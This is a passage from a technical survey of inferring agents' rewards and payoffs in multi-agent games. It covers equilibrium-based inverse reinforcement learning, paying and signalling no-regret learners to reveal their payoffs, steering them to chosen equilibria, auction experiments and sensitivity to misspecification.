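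Prior knowledge mattered even more in a simulated football game. Lin and colleagues inferred rewards from two players' policies and gave them to a new player, who faced an opponent with the true rewards. With only a vague prior that having the ball is good, the new player won none of 5,000 games and lost 32 percent. With detailed prior knowledge of where goals are scored and which rewards should be equal, it won 25.3 percent and lost 24.8 percent.

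### Noisy agents in large games

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that tolerates mistakes and works in games too large to list every state. They introduced the logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium. To define it for a one-off game, imagine the players revising their actions in turn. Each player sees the others' current actions and chooses an action with probability

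$$P(a_i\mid a_{-i})\;\propto\;e^{\lambda r_i(a_i,a_{-i})}.$$

If they continue long enough, the probability of each joint action settles down, and this long-run distribution is the equilibrium.

In a quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, players respond to the others' strategies and choose independently. In the earlier game where two players each earn 1 for choosing the same side of the road, they choose the same side half the time in the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 2. In the new equilibrium they match 88 percent of the time, because each reacts to the side the other has actually chosen.

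For a Markov game, Yu and colleagues work backwards from the last step, adding expected future rewards and a bonus for randomising to the immediate reward. The probability of a joint action has no simple formula, but the probability of each agent's action given the others' actions does. They therefore look for the rewards that maximise the product of these conditional probabilities, a method called maximum pseudolikelihood.

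Even these probabilities require a sum over all possible courses of play, which adversarial training avoids. For each agent, one neural network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the actions of an imitating policy $q_i$, and the policy learns to fool it. The network's estimate that an action came from the demonstrations has the form

$$D_i=\frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_i}+q_i(a_i\mid s)},\qquad f_i=g_i(s,a_i)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

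After training, $g_i$ serves as the estimated reward. The terms in $h_i$ are there to absorb shaping.

Yu and colleagues used 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each from simulated agents. In a competitive game, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for an earlier adversarial method. In a cooperative navigation task, the imitating policies scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the demonstrators and −391 for random play. The demonstrators were trained to maximise reward, so these tests do not show how the method handles agents that are still learning.

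### What one equilibrium leaves open

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the whole feasible set instead of choosing one reward function. Suppose the agents play a Nash equilibrium without randomising. As long as the others keep to it, agent *i*'s reward must have the form

$$r_i(s,a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i(s')-A_i(s,a_i).$$

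Here $V_i$ can be any function of the state. $A_i$ is the loss from choosing a different action, so it is zero for the observed action and at least zero for the others. The equilibrium does not restrict agent *i*'s rewards for joint actions in which another agent deviates.

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with the stag hunt. Two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and 0 each if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. An analyst who sees them hunt only stag learns that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The same behaviour also fits a game in which stag is the best choice whatever the other hunter does, and one in which hunting different animals is an equilibrium.

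Regularisation narrows the set. It gives each agent a bonus for randomising, which turns the Nash equilibrium into a quantal response equilibrium. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, one hunter has λ = 0.5 and hunts stag 78 percent of the time, while the other has λ = 1 and hunts stag 89 percent of the time. Let *x* be the gain from choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and *y* the gain from choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. If both hunters have the same payoffs, their log-odds of hunting stag give

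$$0.5\,(0.89x-0.11y)=1.27,\qquad 0.78x-0.22y=2.09,$$

so *x* ≈ 3 and *y* ≈ 1. The analyst can now tell that the hunters want to match, though not what either earns from any outcome.

Freihaut and Ramponi attribute this to regularisation making the equilibrium unique. Although it is unique here, it need not be. If both hunters had λ = 4, there would also be an equilibrium in which they hunt hare about 97 percent of the time. The extra information comes from the noise itself, as it did in the Stackelberg games.

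In larger games, noisy play reveals only each action's average reward over the other players' actions. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in a zero-sum game the analyst can recover the rewards up to a constant if each reward is the sum of two parts, each depending on one player's action. Their bound on the number of observations needed grows as the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also studies noisy zero-sum play and defines the set of rewards that fit the observed play when the analyst knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities.

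### The cost of the wrong reward structure

Fu and colleagues used the game of chicken to show how this ambiguity can affect predictions. Two drivers approach an intersection. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains a little, but if both go straight they crash. Fu and colleagues applied their single-agent method to an equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver's inferred reward was 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the other driver did. The second driver's inferred reward was higher for going straight.

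These rewards explain the observed behaviour perfectly but omit the conflict between the drivers, since one likes to swerve and the other likes to go straight. If the second driver were replaced by one who always swerves, the inferred rewards would predict that the first still swerves, whereas under the true payoffs the first would go straight.

Fu and colleagues measured the cost in simulated first-price auctions with four bidders. They inferred one bidder's payoffs, then lowered the rivals' average values by 1 and let all the bidders adapt. The table shows the average earnings of the bidder whose payoffs they inferred.

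| Bidder's strategy | Original rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with true payoffs | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copy the original bidding rule | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Infer payoffs with a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Infer only the value of the item | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against weaker rivals, the bidder lost 21 percent of the possible earnings when using the neural network's payoffs and 17 percent when copying the old rule. Results varied too much between runs to rank these two methods. The last method lost only about 1 percent because the analyst had specified that a winner earns the item's value minus the price, which left only one number to infer. Fu and colleagues suggest that an analyst who does not know the payoff structure could instead observe the same agent with different opponents.

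### Imperfect play and imperfect observation

If competitors play suboptimally, their behaviour may not be an exact equilibrium under any plausible rewards. Lin and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Wang and Klabjan that instead looks for rewards that minimise how far the competitors' performance falls short of equilibrium players'. As in one-off games, this can give the wrong answer if the competitors are still learning and their errors are all in the same direction.

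Sometimes the agents' behaviour fits the model but the analyst has only noisy, incomplete measurements of it. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations*, infer drivers' objectives from such measurements of their cars. Each driver has a cost function with unknown weights on quantities such as speed, acceleration and distance from other cars.

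Earlier methods put the measurements directly into the equations that an equilibrium must satisfy, then found the weights that came closest to solving them. These equations involve each driver's accelerations as well as positions. If an analyst measures a car's position every tenth of a second with a standard error of 10 centimetres, calculating acceleration from three successive positions gives a standard error of about 24 metres per second squared, several times the deceleration of emergency braking.

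Peters and colleagues estimate the cars' true paths and the weights together. They search for the paths closest to the measurements, requiring the paths to be an equilibrium under the estimated weights. This fills in missing measurements and predicts where the cars will go next. In simulated traffic, the method was more accurate than earlier ones and more robust to noise and missing data.

The model assumes an open-loop equilibrium, in which drivers commit to a whole sequence of actions without planning to react to what they see later. Updating the estimates as new data arrive makes this assumption less restrictive. But the method still treats every departure from equilibrium as measurement error, so it could attribute a driver's poor judgement to noise or to an unusual preference.

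### Copying behaviour and withstanding deviations

An imitator that copies the agents' joint behaviour perfectly can still fail when one agent deviates. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, consider a routing app that learns from an expert's recommendations. The value gap is how much worse off drivers are with the app than with the expert if everyone follows the recommendations. The regret gap is how much more a driver could gain by ignoring the app than by ignoring the expert. Tang and colleagues prove that an app can match the expert exactly in every situation that arises, giving a value gap of zero, and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the task.

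*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states. In the first state, player 2 chooses which of the other two comes next. One ends the contest with nothing for either player. The other leads to a version of matching pennies that favours player 1, so player 2 avoids it in equilibrium. Demonstrations of equilibrium play therefore never show how player 1 would play there. Suppose that in this state player 1 wins 3 from player 2 if their choices match and loses 1 if they don't. By mixing evenly, player 1 wins 1 on average. But if an imitator of player 1 always makes the same choice, player 2 can go there and win 1 every time.

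This deviation would be a mistake against the expert but is profitable against the copy. More demonstrations of the same equilibrium would not help. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some games no method that uses only recorded demonstrations can get close to equilibrium, even with unlimited data and known transition probabilities.

Inferring rewards does not automatically solve the problem. Player 2's choice shows only that the unseen state is no better for player 2 than the alternative, so most of that state's payoffs remain unknown. The analyst must either assume some connection between rewards in the unseen state and those in observed states, or be able to ask the expert what to do there. The first efficient algorithm that queries the expert needed a number of queries proportional to 1/ε⁸ to get within ε of equilibrium. *Rate optimal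 learning of equilibria from data* reduces this to 1/ε², so halving the error takes 4 times as many queries instead of 256 times as many. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) extends the theory to games with too many states to treat separately.

### People who know they are being observed

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them may choose actions that show it what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this in cooperative IRL, a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. They prove that the person can do better by acting differently from how they would alone, because an action that is slightly worse in itself may teach the robot more about the reward function.

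Suppose a packet of tea is worth *t* to a person and a packet of coffee is worth 1 − *t*, and the robot initially considers all values of *t* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person buys one packet, which can be tea, coffee or an equal mixture worth 0.5. The robot then buys ten packets of tea, ten of coffee, or six of each.

Shopping alone, a person with *t* = 0.55 would buy tea. A robot that interprets that purchase as ordinary optimal behaviour concludes that *t* is between 0.5 and 1, so it buys ten packets of tea, which are worth 5.5 to the person, when six of each would have been worth 6. The person therefore does better by buying the mixture, which loses 0.05 now but gains 0.5 from the robot's purchase.

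If the robot expects this, buying tea gives a total of 11*t* and buying the mixture gives 6.5. The person therefore buys tea only if *t* is above 0.59, and buys the mixture if *t* is between 0.41 and 0.59. An analyst who assumes that the person is buying what they like best would infer from the mixture that they are exactly indifferent (*t* = 0.5). Someone buying tea has a *t* above 0.5 if they are shopping only for themselves, but above 0.59 if they are teaching the robot, so the analyst has to know whether the person knew they were being observed.

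## Paying and signalling to learn payoffs

A platform or an employer can often change what it pays people and what it tells them. An analyst in this position can use payments to solve two problems that observation alone cannot. A payment has a known value, so it fixes the scale of an agent's payoffs. It can also bring agents into situations they would otherwise avoid.

### Why past payments get in the way

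Suppose an agent values action A at 0.7 and action B at 0.3, and an analyst wants to measure the difference, 0.4. The analyst can pay the agent for choosing B and raise the payment until the agent switches. An agent that always takes the best current option will switch when the payment passes 0.4.

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues explain that this fails with learners because earlier payments still affect their choices. Suppose the analyst starts from zero and raises the payment by 0.1 every 100 rounds, and the agent uses exponential weights, which favours whichever action would have earned more in total so far. When the payment reaches the true gap of 0.4, A is still ahead by a total of 100. The agent begins to favour B only after 100 rounds at 0.8, so the estimate is twice the true gap. Raising the payment more slowly doesn't help, because A then builds up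 a larger lead.

If the analyst assumes only that the agent has no regret, they may learn nothing from its behaviour for a long time. Suppose the analyst pays nothing for 100 rounds, then pays the agent 0.8 each time it chooses B for another 100, and the agent picks the better action in every round. It has earned 40 more than it would have by sticking to either action, so its total regret is −40. If the payments then stop, the agent can choose B, the worse action, for 100 more rounds before its regret returns to zero.

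### A zero-sum game against the agent

In Zhang and colleagues' solution, the analyst keeps adjusting the payments as a player in a zero-sum game against the agent. The agent tries to maximize its payoff plus payment, and the analyst tries to minimize the same total. Payments must lie between 0 and 2 and average 1 across the agent's actions, so the analyst cannot pay nothing. The analyst's best strategy is to pay more for the actions the agent likes less, until all actions are equally attractive. In the example, the analyst pays 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, which makes each action worth 1.5.

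The analyst can find these payments without knowing the payoffs. The first payment is 1 for every action. If the agent then chooses its *m* actions with probabilities $x^t$ in round *t*, the next payments are

$$p^{t+1}=\Pi\big(p^t-\eta x^t\big),\qquad \eta=\sqrt{m/T},$$

where *T* is the number of rounds and Π moves the result to the nearest allowed payments. With two actions, every time the agent chooses A, the payment for A falls by η/2 and the payment for B rises by η/2. If *T* = 10,000 and the agent keeps choosing A, the payments reach 0.8 and 1.2 after about 28 rounds. A learner may well continue with A beyond that point, pushing the payment for B too high, then switch to B and push it back down. The average payments still settle at the right values.

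This happens because both the analyst and the agent have little regret. Paying 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B throughout would have held the agent's average total to 1.5. The analyst updates the payments with a no-regret algorithm, so the agent's average total can't be much above 1.5. Since the agent also has little regret, neither action's average value can be much above 1.5 either. The two average values add up to exactly 3, because the payoffs sum to 1 and the payments to 2, so both must be close to 1.5. The average payment for B is therefore about 0.4 above the average payment for A. If the analyst's and the agent's average regrets add up to 0.01, the estimated gap is off by at most 0.02.

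The estimated payoffs are the negatives of the average payments. Here they are −0.8 and −1.2, which are the true payoffs minus 1.5. As with other methods, this offset remains unknown. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an agent whose total regret stays below *C*√*T*, reaching an error of at most ε takes at most a constant times $(m^3+C^2m^2)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

### Separating several agents with signals

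When there are several agents, each one's payoffs depend on what the others do, so the analyst has to keep the others' actions fixed. Zhang and colleagues do this with private signals. To learn Row's payoffs when Column plays Left, the analyst sends Column the signal "Left" and pays Column 2 for obeying. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, obeying always gives Column at least 1 more than disobeying, so the number of rounds in which Column disobeys is at most its total regret. Row receives a signal used only in rounds when the analyst is studying Row's payoffs, and the analyst plays the zero-sum game against Row. The analyst then repeats this with Column held at Right, and afterwards studies Column with Row held at Up and at Down.

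Suppose that *v* = 2 and that the analyst scales up the payments to allow for payoffs of up to 2. The average payment for Down ends up 1 above the payment for Up when Column is at Left, and 1 below it when Column is at Right. The analyst has then learned both of Row's payoff differences, in units of money, without knowing any of Row's payoffs in advance or waiting for the players to reach equilibrium.

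The signals also divide each agent's history into separate parts. Without them, an agent could build up a large negative regret while the analyst studied the others, and then act arbitrarily when its own turn came. The method therefore assumes that agents have no regret within each signal, meaning that an agent's total regret over the rounds in which it saw a particular signal stays below *C*√*T*. Software can meet this condition by running a separate copy of its learning algorithm for each signal, but an agent that ignores the signals and learns from all its rounds together may not.

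Let *n* be the number of agents and *M* the number of joint actions. The method needs a number of rounds that is polynomial in *M* and *C* and proportional to 1/ε². Zhang and colleagues also prove that, up to constant factors, every method needs at least

$$\max\Big\{\frac{nM\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log M},\;\frac{C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}$$

rounds. The first term comes from counting information. The agents have about *nM* payoffs between them, and a round in which everyone takes a single action reveals only which of *M* things happened. The second comes from the regret that the assumption allows. An agent could act as if its payoffs were slightly different and still keep its regret below the limit, so nobody could distinguish it from an agent that really had those payoffs.

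### Faster tests, and games with several steps

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, make the obvious method work by giving every test a new signal, which they call a context. They assume that an agent starts learning afresh in each context, so earlier payments no longer matter.

A payment very close to the true gap is uninformative, because the agent is then nearly indifferent and may choose either action. Yorulmaz and Başar therefore test two payments at a time, one quarter and three quarters of the way through the range of possible gaps, since at most one of them can be too close. In the example with a gap of 0.4 and *C* = 1, the range starts at 0 to 1, and the analyst tests payments for B of 0.25 and 0.75 for 256 rounds each. At 0.75, B is better by 0.35. The agent's total regret is at most √256 = 16, so it chooses A at most 45 times and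 B in over 80 percent of rounds. After allowing for regret, the analyst concludes that the gap is at most 0.83. Each pair of tests shrinks the range by at least a sixth. Narrower ranges require longer tests, so the last few take most of the time, and the total time is proportional to *m*/ε², compared with *m*³/ε² for the zero-sum method.

The reduction in rounds is much larger with several agents, where the faster method's number of rounds grows in proportion to *Mn*³/ε². With ten agents, three actions each, *C* = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 6 × 10⁹ rounds before constant factors, compared with about 6 × 10¹⁸ for the bound in Zhang and colleagues' proof. However, the faster method needs millions of different contexts in such a game, whereas the zero-sum method gives each agent four signals. A program can start afresh in each context, but a person who recognises the same game under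 a new label probably won't.

Yorulmaz and Başar also extend the method to sequential games, where the analyst sees only the moves the players actually make. By paying the players, the analyst can get them to reach decision points they avoid in equilibrium. To study one player's choice at one decision point, the analyst fixes a plan for everyone and pays the other players to follow it. The analyst also compensates the player under study if another player departs from the plan. Otherwise the player might avoid an action because of how the others would respond to it, and the analyst would never observe that response. The analyst then counts how often the player takes the action being studied, using only rounds in which play reached that point and everyone else followed the plan.

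The number of rounds this takes depends on the probability that chance allows play to reach each decision point. If ρ is the smallest of these probabilities, a number of rounds proportional to 1/(ρ²ε²) is guaranteed to be enough, so a decision point that can be reached only once in a hundred rounds multiplies that number by 10,000. The lower bound on the rounds needed grows only like 1/ρ, so better methods may exist. The analyst also has to repeat the tests for every combination of complete plans, and there are over a trillion combinations in the earlier example of two players with twenty two-way decisions each.

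### Steering agents to a chosen equilibrium

These researchers use the learned payoffs mainly to steer agents to a better outcome. Yorulmaz and Başar illustrate this with a version of the stag hunt.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| Hare | 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

If both hunters have learned to hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows how to move them to stag when the analyst knows the payoffs. The analyst pays each hunter a small bonus α for hunting stag, plus 1 if the other hunts hare. Hunting stag then earns 1 + α whatever the other does, while hunting hare earns at most 0.7. Once both hunt stag, the analyst pays only the bonuses.

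A smaller bonus costs less, but learners may disobey more often, because in some games the bonus is all an agent loses by disobeying. If total regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$, then under the best compromise both the average payment and the share of disobedient rounds shrink like $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constant factors, both are about 10 percent after 10,000 rounds and 1 percent after 100 million.

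The average payment can shrink towards zero, but no fixed total budget is enough. Zhang, Farina and colleagues describe players who stay in a bad equilibrium while it remains one, and collect the money whenever payments disturb it, until the analyst's budget runs out. The researchers also prove that payments alone cannot always lead players to an equilibrium in which they randomise. If the analyst can also give private recommendations, they can steer players to these equilibria and to correlated ones.

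An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs can learn them first. Zhang and colleagues prove that this brings the analyst within an amount proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ of the best long-run result, after subtracting payments. Against some no-regret agents, even an analyst who knew the payoffs from the start could not beat that result in the long run. Because the estimated payoffs still contain some error, the analyst has to raise each agent's payment by twice that error to be sure the agent obeys.

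Yorulmaz and Başar mix learning and steering in sequential games, using about $T^{3/4}$ of the *T* rounds for learning. Disobedience and the analyst's shortfall again shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, but average payments shrink only like $T^{-1/8}$. Halving the bound on the average payment therefore takes 256 times as many rounds. Individual payments can also be large, since the analyst may have to compensate players for something that rarely happens. With two players and 50,000 rounds, the algorithm sets the compensation at about 62 in a game where payoffs are at most 1.

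In 20 simulated runs of the stag hunt, the players began to follow recommendations after their first few updates. The recommendations started close to an even mix and moved towards stag more slowly. In ten runs of Kuhn poker, a simple two-player card game, disobedience, payments and the analyst's shortfall all fell over 50,000 steering rounds after an unsteady start. These tests are fairly gentle, because hunting stag together was already an equilibrium and the analyst's favourite outcome, and all the players used a standard learning algorithm. The curves also leave out the learning rounds, when the analyst pays the most to influence behaviour, and do not show how accurate the inferred payoffs were.

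### What learning costs

In the two-action example, the agent ends up choosing A and B about equally often and collects around 1 per round, the largest possible difference between its payoffs. Ten thousand rounds therefore cost about 10,000. Zhang and colleagues show that no method can avoid such costs in every game. They describe a game in which an extra agent can shut down the interaction among the others and prefers to do so. The analyst learns about the others only in rounds when this agent lets them interact, and must pay for each of those rounds.

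The number of joint actions is a more basic obstacle. Ten agents with three actions each have 393,660 payoff differences, and one round reveals at most 16 bits. Learning only whether each difference is high or low would therefore take at least about 25,000 rounds, or about 1.5 billion with 20 agents. This assumes that the payoffs are unrelated. There is far less to learn when a few features determine them, as with travel times on a road network, but neither method uses this. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an analyst could steer agents well without learning all their payoffs.

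### Agents that look ahead

A no-regret learner reacts to past payments without considering how the analyst will use the information. Suppose the analyst plans to pay the agent to choose B for years after the learning stage, offering just enough to cover the estimated gap. An agent that foresees this could act during the learning stage as if the gap were 0.8 instead of 0.4. The payments would then settle at 0.6 for A and 1.4 for B, with the agent choosing both equally often. Its true total would be 1.3 from A and 1.7 from B, an average of 1.5, which is the same as it would have earned by acting honestly. It would then earn 0.4 more per round after the learning stage.

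This agent has an average regret of 0.2, because always choosing B against the same payments would have earned 1.7. Like the cooperating players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it does well despite its regret, but it violates the method's assumption. With several agents, such an agent could easily use the special signal to recognise when to pretend.

Pretending can have a downside under other schemes. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) considers a person who already prefers the sustainable option but imitates someone less responsible to attract better incentives. The person loses some utility by making choices that don't suit them, so imitation helps them only if the offers improve enough. An honest learner's owner may also look ahead, like the owners in Kolumbus and Nisan's examples who gain by entering false payoffs.

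### Analysts who can only change their own strategy

Some analysts can't pay the other agents and can influence them only through their own play. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that such an analyst cannot always learn enough to do well against a no-regret learner. Their proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. In both, the analyst chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left or Right. The analyst does not know which game they are playing.

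| Outcome | Analyst's payoff | Learner's payoff, game 1 | Learner's payoff, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1 the learner always prefers Right, so the analyst should play Bottom and earn 0.1. In game 2 the learner prefers Left if the analyst plays Top more than half the time, so the analyst could earn almost 0.5 by playing Top just over half the time.

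Now suppose the learner always plays Right. An analyst who wants to do well in game 1 must respond with Bottom almost every time. But Right is also the learner's best reply to Bottom in game 2, so the learner has almost no regret in either game and behaves the same way in both. Trying Top occasionally does not help, because the learner can keep playing Right until the analyst has played Top often enough to threaten the learner's regret guarantee, and only then start learning normally. Whatever strategy the analyst adopts, there is some no-regret learner against which the analyst loses a fixed amount of payoff per round in one of the two games.

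The theorem applies to analysts who also want to earn as much as they can. An analyst who cared only about information could play Top in every round and see whether the learner moved to Left. This would reduce the analyst's earnings by 0.1 per round in game 1 and by almost 0.5 per round in game 2.

Knowing more about how the learner chooses can make up for the lack of payments, as it did with noisy followers. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give two more cases of this. In the first, the learner has two actions and always moves towards the better reply to the analyst's last strategy, so the direction of each move shows which reply is better. The analyst can then search for the mixture of Top and Bottom at which the direction reverses. In the second, the learner uses mirror ascent, a family of rules that includes exponential weights, and the analyst knows the rule's exact form and step size. The analyst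 can then play each action in turn and invert the learner's steps as before.

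## Testing estimates and detecting a wrong behavioural model

Analysts can rarely check estimated payoffs against the true ones, which are usually unknown. Laboratory experiments are an exception because researchers set the payoffs, so they can withhold them from an estimation method and measure how close its estimates come.

### Auctions in which the researchers set the values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, ran simulated advertising auctions with 120 people in 24 groups of five. Each session had 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. Each auction sold five positions on a page, whose chances of attracting a click ranged from 2 to 38 percent. The researchers randomly assigned each bidder a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins.

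Half the groups used the generalised second-price format, as Bing did. The others used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, where each advertiser pays the amount their presence costs the others. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy in a VCG auction whatever the others do, so we have unusually good reason to expect equilibrium. In each format, half the groups knew their values from the start and half had to work them out from their earnings.

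Bidding never settled, and people changed their bids more often as the session went on, even in VCG auctions where they knew their values. They did learn something, since by the end their average regret had fallen to about 15 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. But over the second half of the session, regret was under 6 percent for the highest-value bidders and over 50 percent for the lowest-value ones.

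Part of this difference arises because a sensible bidder with a value of 21 usually gets the worst position, where the clicks are worth only 0.42 coins an auction, so a small overpayment is a large share of the possible earnings. But the lowest-value bidders also lost more in coins, because they bid too much. Nisan and Noti suggest that people who should have been losing got frustrated and kept trying to win. Differences in skill or education cannot explain the pattern, because bidders received their values at random.

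None of the 60 people in the generalised second-price auctions beat the best fixed bid, although some of the Bing advertisers apparently did. The behaviour of people bidding by hand may therefore be a poor guide to that of bidding software, and vice versa.

Nisan and Noti then estimated each bidder's value from the second half of the auctions. For the generalised second-price format, they compared the least-regret value with two equilibrium methods. One treats a bidder's average bid as a best response to the range of bids the bidder faced. The other assumes that the bids in every auction form one particular equilibrium, and adjusts the bids slightly when they don't. Only 13 percent of the auctions fitted that equilibrium without adjustment. For VCG auctions, the equilibrium estimate is the bidder's average bid.

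| Auction format | Method | Error (root mean square, as a share of the true value) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised second-price | Minimum regret | 25.5% |
| | Best response to the range of bids | 28.9% |
| | Equilibrium in every auction | 30.6% |
| VCG | Minimum regret | 23.37% |
| | Average bid | 23.38% |

Only the difference between 25.5 and 30.6 percent was statistically significant. Minimum regret therefore did at least as well as the equilibrium methods while assuming less. An analyst can also use it without deciding which equilibrium the bidders are in. But an error of a quarter of the true value is still large.

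Every method did worst on the low-value bidders. In the VCG auctions, the error was around 40 percent (about 8 coins) for a value of 21 and 13 percent (about 6 coins) for a value of 45. In the generalised second-price auctions, the average minimum-regret estimate of the lowest value was 29 coins. All the methods assume that people bid what is profitable for them, so a low-value bidder who bids too much looks like a higher-value bidder who bids sensibly.

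Discarding unusual bids did not help, because the overbidding was not confined to a few auctions. Dividing each estimate by the typical error for bidders in the same position did help, but Nisan and Noti calculated those typical errors from the true values. A real analyst would not know the true values and would need to get the typical errors from another experiment.

### Quantal regret on the same auctions and on small games

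Nisan and Noti also used this experiment to test quantal regret, which averages candidate values instead of picking the one with the least regret. They ran a second test on Selten and Chmura's data, which cover 108 sessions of twelve games with two players and two actions each. They hid one of a game's eight payoffs at a time and estimated it from the other seven and the players' choices. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in coins for the auctions and in payoff units for the small games. The auction figures use all 1,500 auctions, so they can't be compared with the percentages above.

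| Data | Equilibrium | Minimum regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised second-price auctions | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |
| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Two-by-two games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |

Quantal regret did best in all three. In the small games, minimum regret beat equilibrium only because of the rounding to whole numbers.

The shape of the regret curves explains much of the improvement in the auctions. For a low-value bidder, regret rises faster above the least-regret value than below it, so averaging lowers an estimate that was usually too high. For a high-value bidder, regret rises faster below the least-regret value than above it.

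However, averaging also pulls every estimate towards the middle of the candidate range. Nisan and Noti considered values from 1 to 60, and the true values ran from 21 to 45. An analyst who ignored the bids and guessed the midpoint, 30.5, for everyone would have had an error of 8.8 coins, lower than that of either equilibrium method in the generalised second-price auctions. Averaging had an error of 5.09, which shows that the bids contributed a great deal, but it would probably have done worse with a range centred further from the true values.

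The choice of λ is a smaller concern. Nisan and Noti set it with their rule of thumb, and quantal regret beat the other methods over a wide range of settings. But the rule appears in the same paper as the tests, so it has not yet been shown to work on data they had not seen. The auction results also come from a single experiment with five possible values. Bidders in a group affect one another, so each format has only twelve independent observations.

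Extra knowledge about a game can change which method is best. In half of the small games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. When Nisan and Noti used that fact, the error fell to 1.66 for minimum regret, 1.94 for quantal regret and 2.35 for equilibrium. None of these tests measured whether the estimates predict what people do after the rules change, which is the main reason for estimating payoffs.

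### Which modelling errors are harmless

The overbidders are an example of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how agents really choose. Most of the theory on its effects concerns one agent in a task with many steps. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a behavioural model as a function *f* that turns a reward function into a policy. The agent really follows some other function *g*. With unlimited data, the analyst ends up with a reward function $\hat R$ that satisfies

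$$f(\hat R)=g(R^*),$$

where *R*\* is the true one. The mismatch is harmless if $\hat R$ is as good as *R*\* for the analyst's purpose.

If an analyst who only wants to find the best policy assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, any mismatch between that assumption and the agent's behaviour can lead to the wrong policy. The Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely, is much more robust. It identifies the best policy as long as the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. For example, suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 0, and an agent chooses them 50, 20 and 30 percent of the time. The analyst will wrongly rank the third option above the second, but will still rank the first highest.

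An analyst who wants the right ranking of all policies can tolerate much less error in the behavioural model. Under the Boltzmann model, the only harmless error is a wrong rationality parameter, because it changes the scale of the rewards but not their order. The same is true of the corresponding parameter in maximum-entropy models, where the agent gets a bonus for randomising.

In these results, an inferred reward function is either right or wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong it is, using a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when their rankings are opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error about either the discount factor or how actions lead to new states can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which they regard as very large.

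A small error in estimating a person's objectives can lead a machine to give that person the wrong advice. For example, a course requires 89.5 units of effort from a student now and brings 100 units of benefit a year later. With a discount factor of 0.90, it is worth 90 − 89.5 = 0.5 to the student. An analyst knows the benefit and correctly infers from the student's choices that the course is worth 0.5, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. The analyst will then estimate the effort at 91 − 0.5 = 90.5, which is about 1 percent too high. A machine that uses this estimate with the correct discount factor will value the course at 90 − 90.5 = −0.5 and advise against it.

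Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. An agent with λ = 1 that gets 0.01 more from A than from B chooses A 50.25 percent of the time. If the analyst measures 49.75 percent, they will infer that the agent prefers B. With 10,000 observed choices, the standard error is half a percentage point, as large as this measurement error. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this problem.

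How much this matters depends on how the analyst uses the rewards. The distance ignores the strength of preferences, so reversing a preference of 0.01 counts as much as reversing one of 100. By acting on the wrong estimate, the agent would lose only 0.01 here and 0.5 in the course example. The loss could be much larger if someone used the estimate in an environment where the payments no longer nearly cancel.

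Prior knowledge about the rewards can also remove the problem. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition between states carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best, so assuming the wrong one may do no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, without such restrictions, the results on discounting and transitions should apply to most behavioural models.

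### When small errors stay small

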